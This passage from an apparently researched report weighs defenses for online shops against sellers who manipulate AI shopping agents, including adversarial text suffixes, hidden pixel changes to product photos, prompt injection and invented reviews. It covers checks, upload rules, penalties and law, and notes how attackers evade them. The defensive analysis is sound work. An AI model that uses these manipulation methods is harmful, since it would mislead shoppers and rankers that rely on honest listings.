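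For text, combining a language model with a pointwise ranker looks more useful than combining similar models. Based on the results of Nimase and colleagues, averaging the rankings of Llama-3.1-8B and the cross-encoder would roughly cancel the effect of added quotations, which helped on one model and hurt on the other. TAP's suffixes would still gain about 0.15 because they worked on both.

**Ranking products with and without their photographs** would show how much each product's place depends on them. If a mop ranks ninth on its description alone and second once the model receives the photographs, the shop could send it for review. The text-only ranking takes relatively little computation because it leaves out the visual tokens. However, good photographs also help honest products, especially when the description is vague. The image-only attack by Du and colleagues moved products by 1.3 places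 on average, which may be too little for this check to detect.

It might be more precise to compare the original photograph with a compressed copy. Both show the same mop, so a listing that hasn't been manipulated should rank about the same with either. If the rank depends on exact pixel values, it could drop sharply with the compressed copy, as the selection rates did in Seip and Hein's test. This comparison would miss an attack that survives compression.

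**Capping how far one edit can raise a product's rank** would slow down a sudden promotion. Suppose a new picture lifts a mop from ninth to fourth on otherwise identical lists. With a cap of two places, the shop would put it seventh until someone had checked the edit. Because a product's rank depends on its competitors, the shop would need to keep the old version of the listing and run both versions through the ranker on a sample of past requests. A cap does nothing about new listings, which have no earlier version, and a patient seller can still rise through a series of small edits. It would also delay the rise of a product whose seller corrects a real mistake.

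### Rules for uploads and edits

Marketplaces already restrict product pictures. Amazon has long required a pure white background for a product's main image and bans added text, logos and borders. Google's rules for product listings prohibit promotional text over the picture. These rules prohibit visible "Best Deal" badges, but a picture that meets all of them can still contain a hidden pixel attack.

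A white-background rule could help in another way if the shop enforced it by setting every background pixel to white. MGEO, the attack by Du and colleagues, penalises changes to the product more heavily than changes to the background, so whitening the background could remove much of its effect. It would also remove the altered frame that Zhuang and colleagues put around a page. An attacker could respond by concentrating the changes on the product, where the shop can't overwrite them. No experiment has measured how much less effective the attack would be.

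Re-encoding every upload as a JPEG is easy to automate. But a seller can download their own picture from the shop, find out which JPEG settings the shop used, and design the next version to withstand them. Varying the settings at random would make this harder, though the seller could then design for a range of settings.

Many attacks depend on repeated trials, so limiting trials should make them slower. TAP tested about 37 texts per product on average. If a shop allowed one change a week, trying that many on a live listing would take more than eight months. The limit fails if the attacker can test elsewhere. A seller can show a commercial agent a private copy of the results page, which the company that runs the agent would have to detect. As Seip and Hein point out, a seller can also test versions of a picture on an open model and upload only the best one, which no one can prevent.

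A shop that keeps every version of a listing could investigate later, when better detectors become available. Repeated uploads that look identical but differ in their pixels would be a reason to look more closely.

Penalties can make an attack unprofitable even if detection is unreliable. Suppose an undetected attack earns a seller $G$, the shop catches it with probability $p$, and a seller who is caught earns nothing and pays a penalty $F$. The attack loses money on average when

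$$F>\frac{1-p}{p}\,G.$$

If the shop catches 60% of attacks, a penalty of 0.67 times the gain is enough. The judge in GEO-Bench flagged 22% of the TAP suffixes written by Qwen2.5-14B, and at that rate the penalty has to be 3.5 times the gain. Larger penalties also do more harm to honest sellers who are wrongly flagged, so a shop needs stronger evidence than a single flag.

Search engines penalize manipulation with demotion or removal. Google's spam policies ban text that a site hides from visitors in order to influence rankings. Under Microsoft's guidelines for Bing, prompt injection can also lead to removal from the results. Both rules cover text, including some of the hidden text that Caville and colleagues tested, but neither clearly addresses changes to pixels.

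The law is clearest on false claims. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. European Union law has banned false consumer reviews since 2022. The invented reviews in the experiments by Jin and colleagues would break these rules in a real online shop.

Hidden pixel changes are harder to classify under EU consumer law, which prohibits practices that mislead the average consumer, because a shopper who looks at the picture sees an accurate photograph. A regulator could argue that the seller misled the consumer through the agent that chose on their behalf, though the law's wording predates such agents.

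Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that demotes a listing for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms generally has to tell the seller why, and whether it used automated tools to decide. A platform that wants to penalise hidden pixel changes should therefore ban them explicitly in its terms, and it needs evidence it can explain to the seller.
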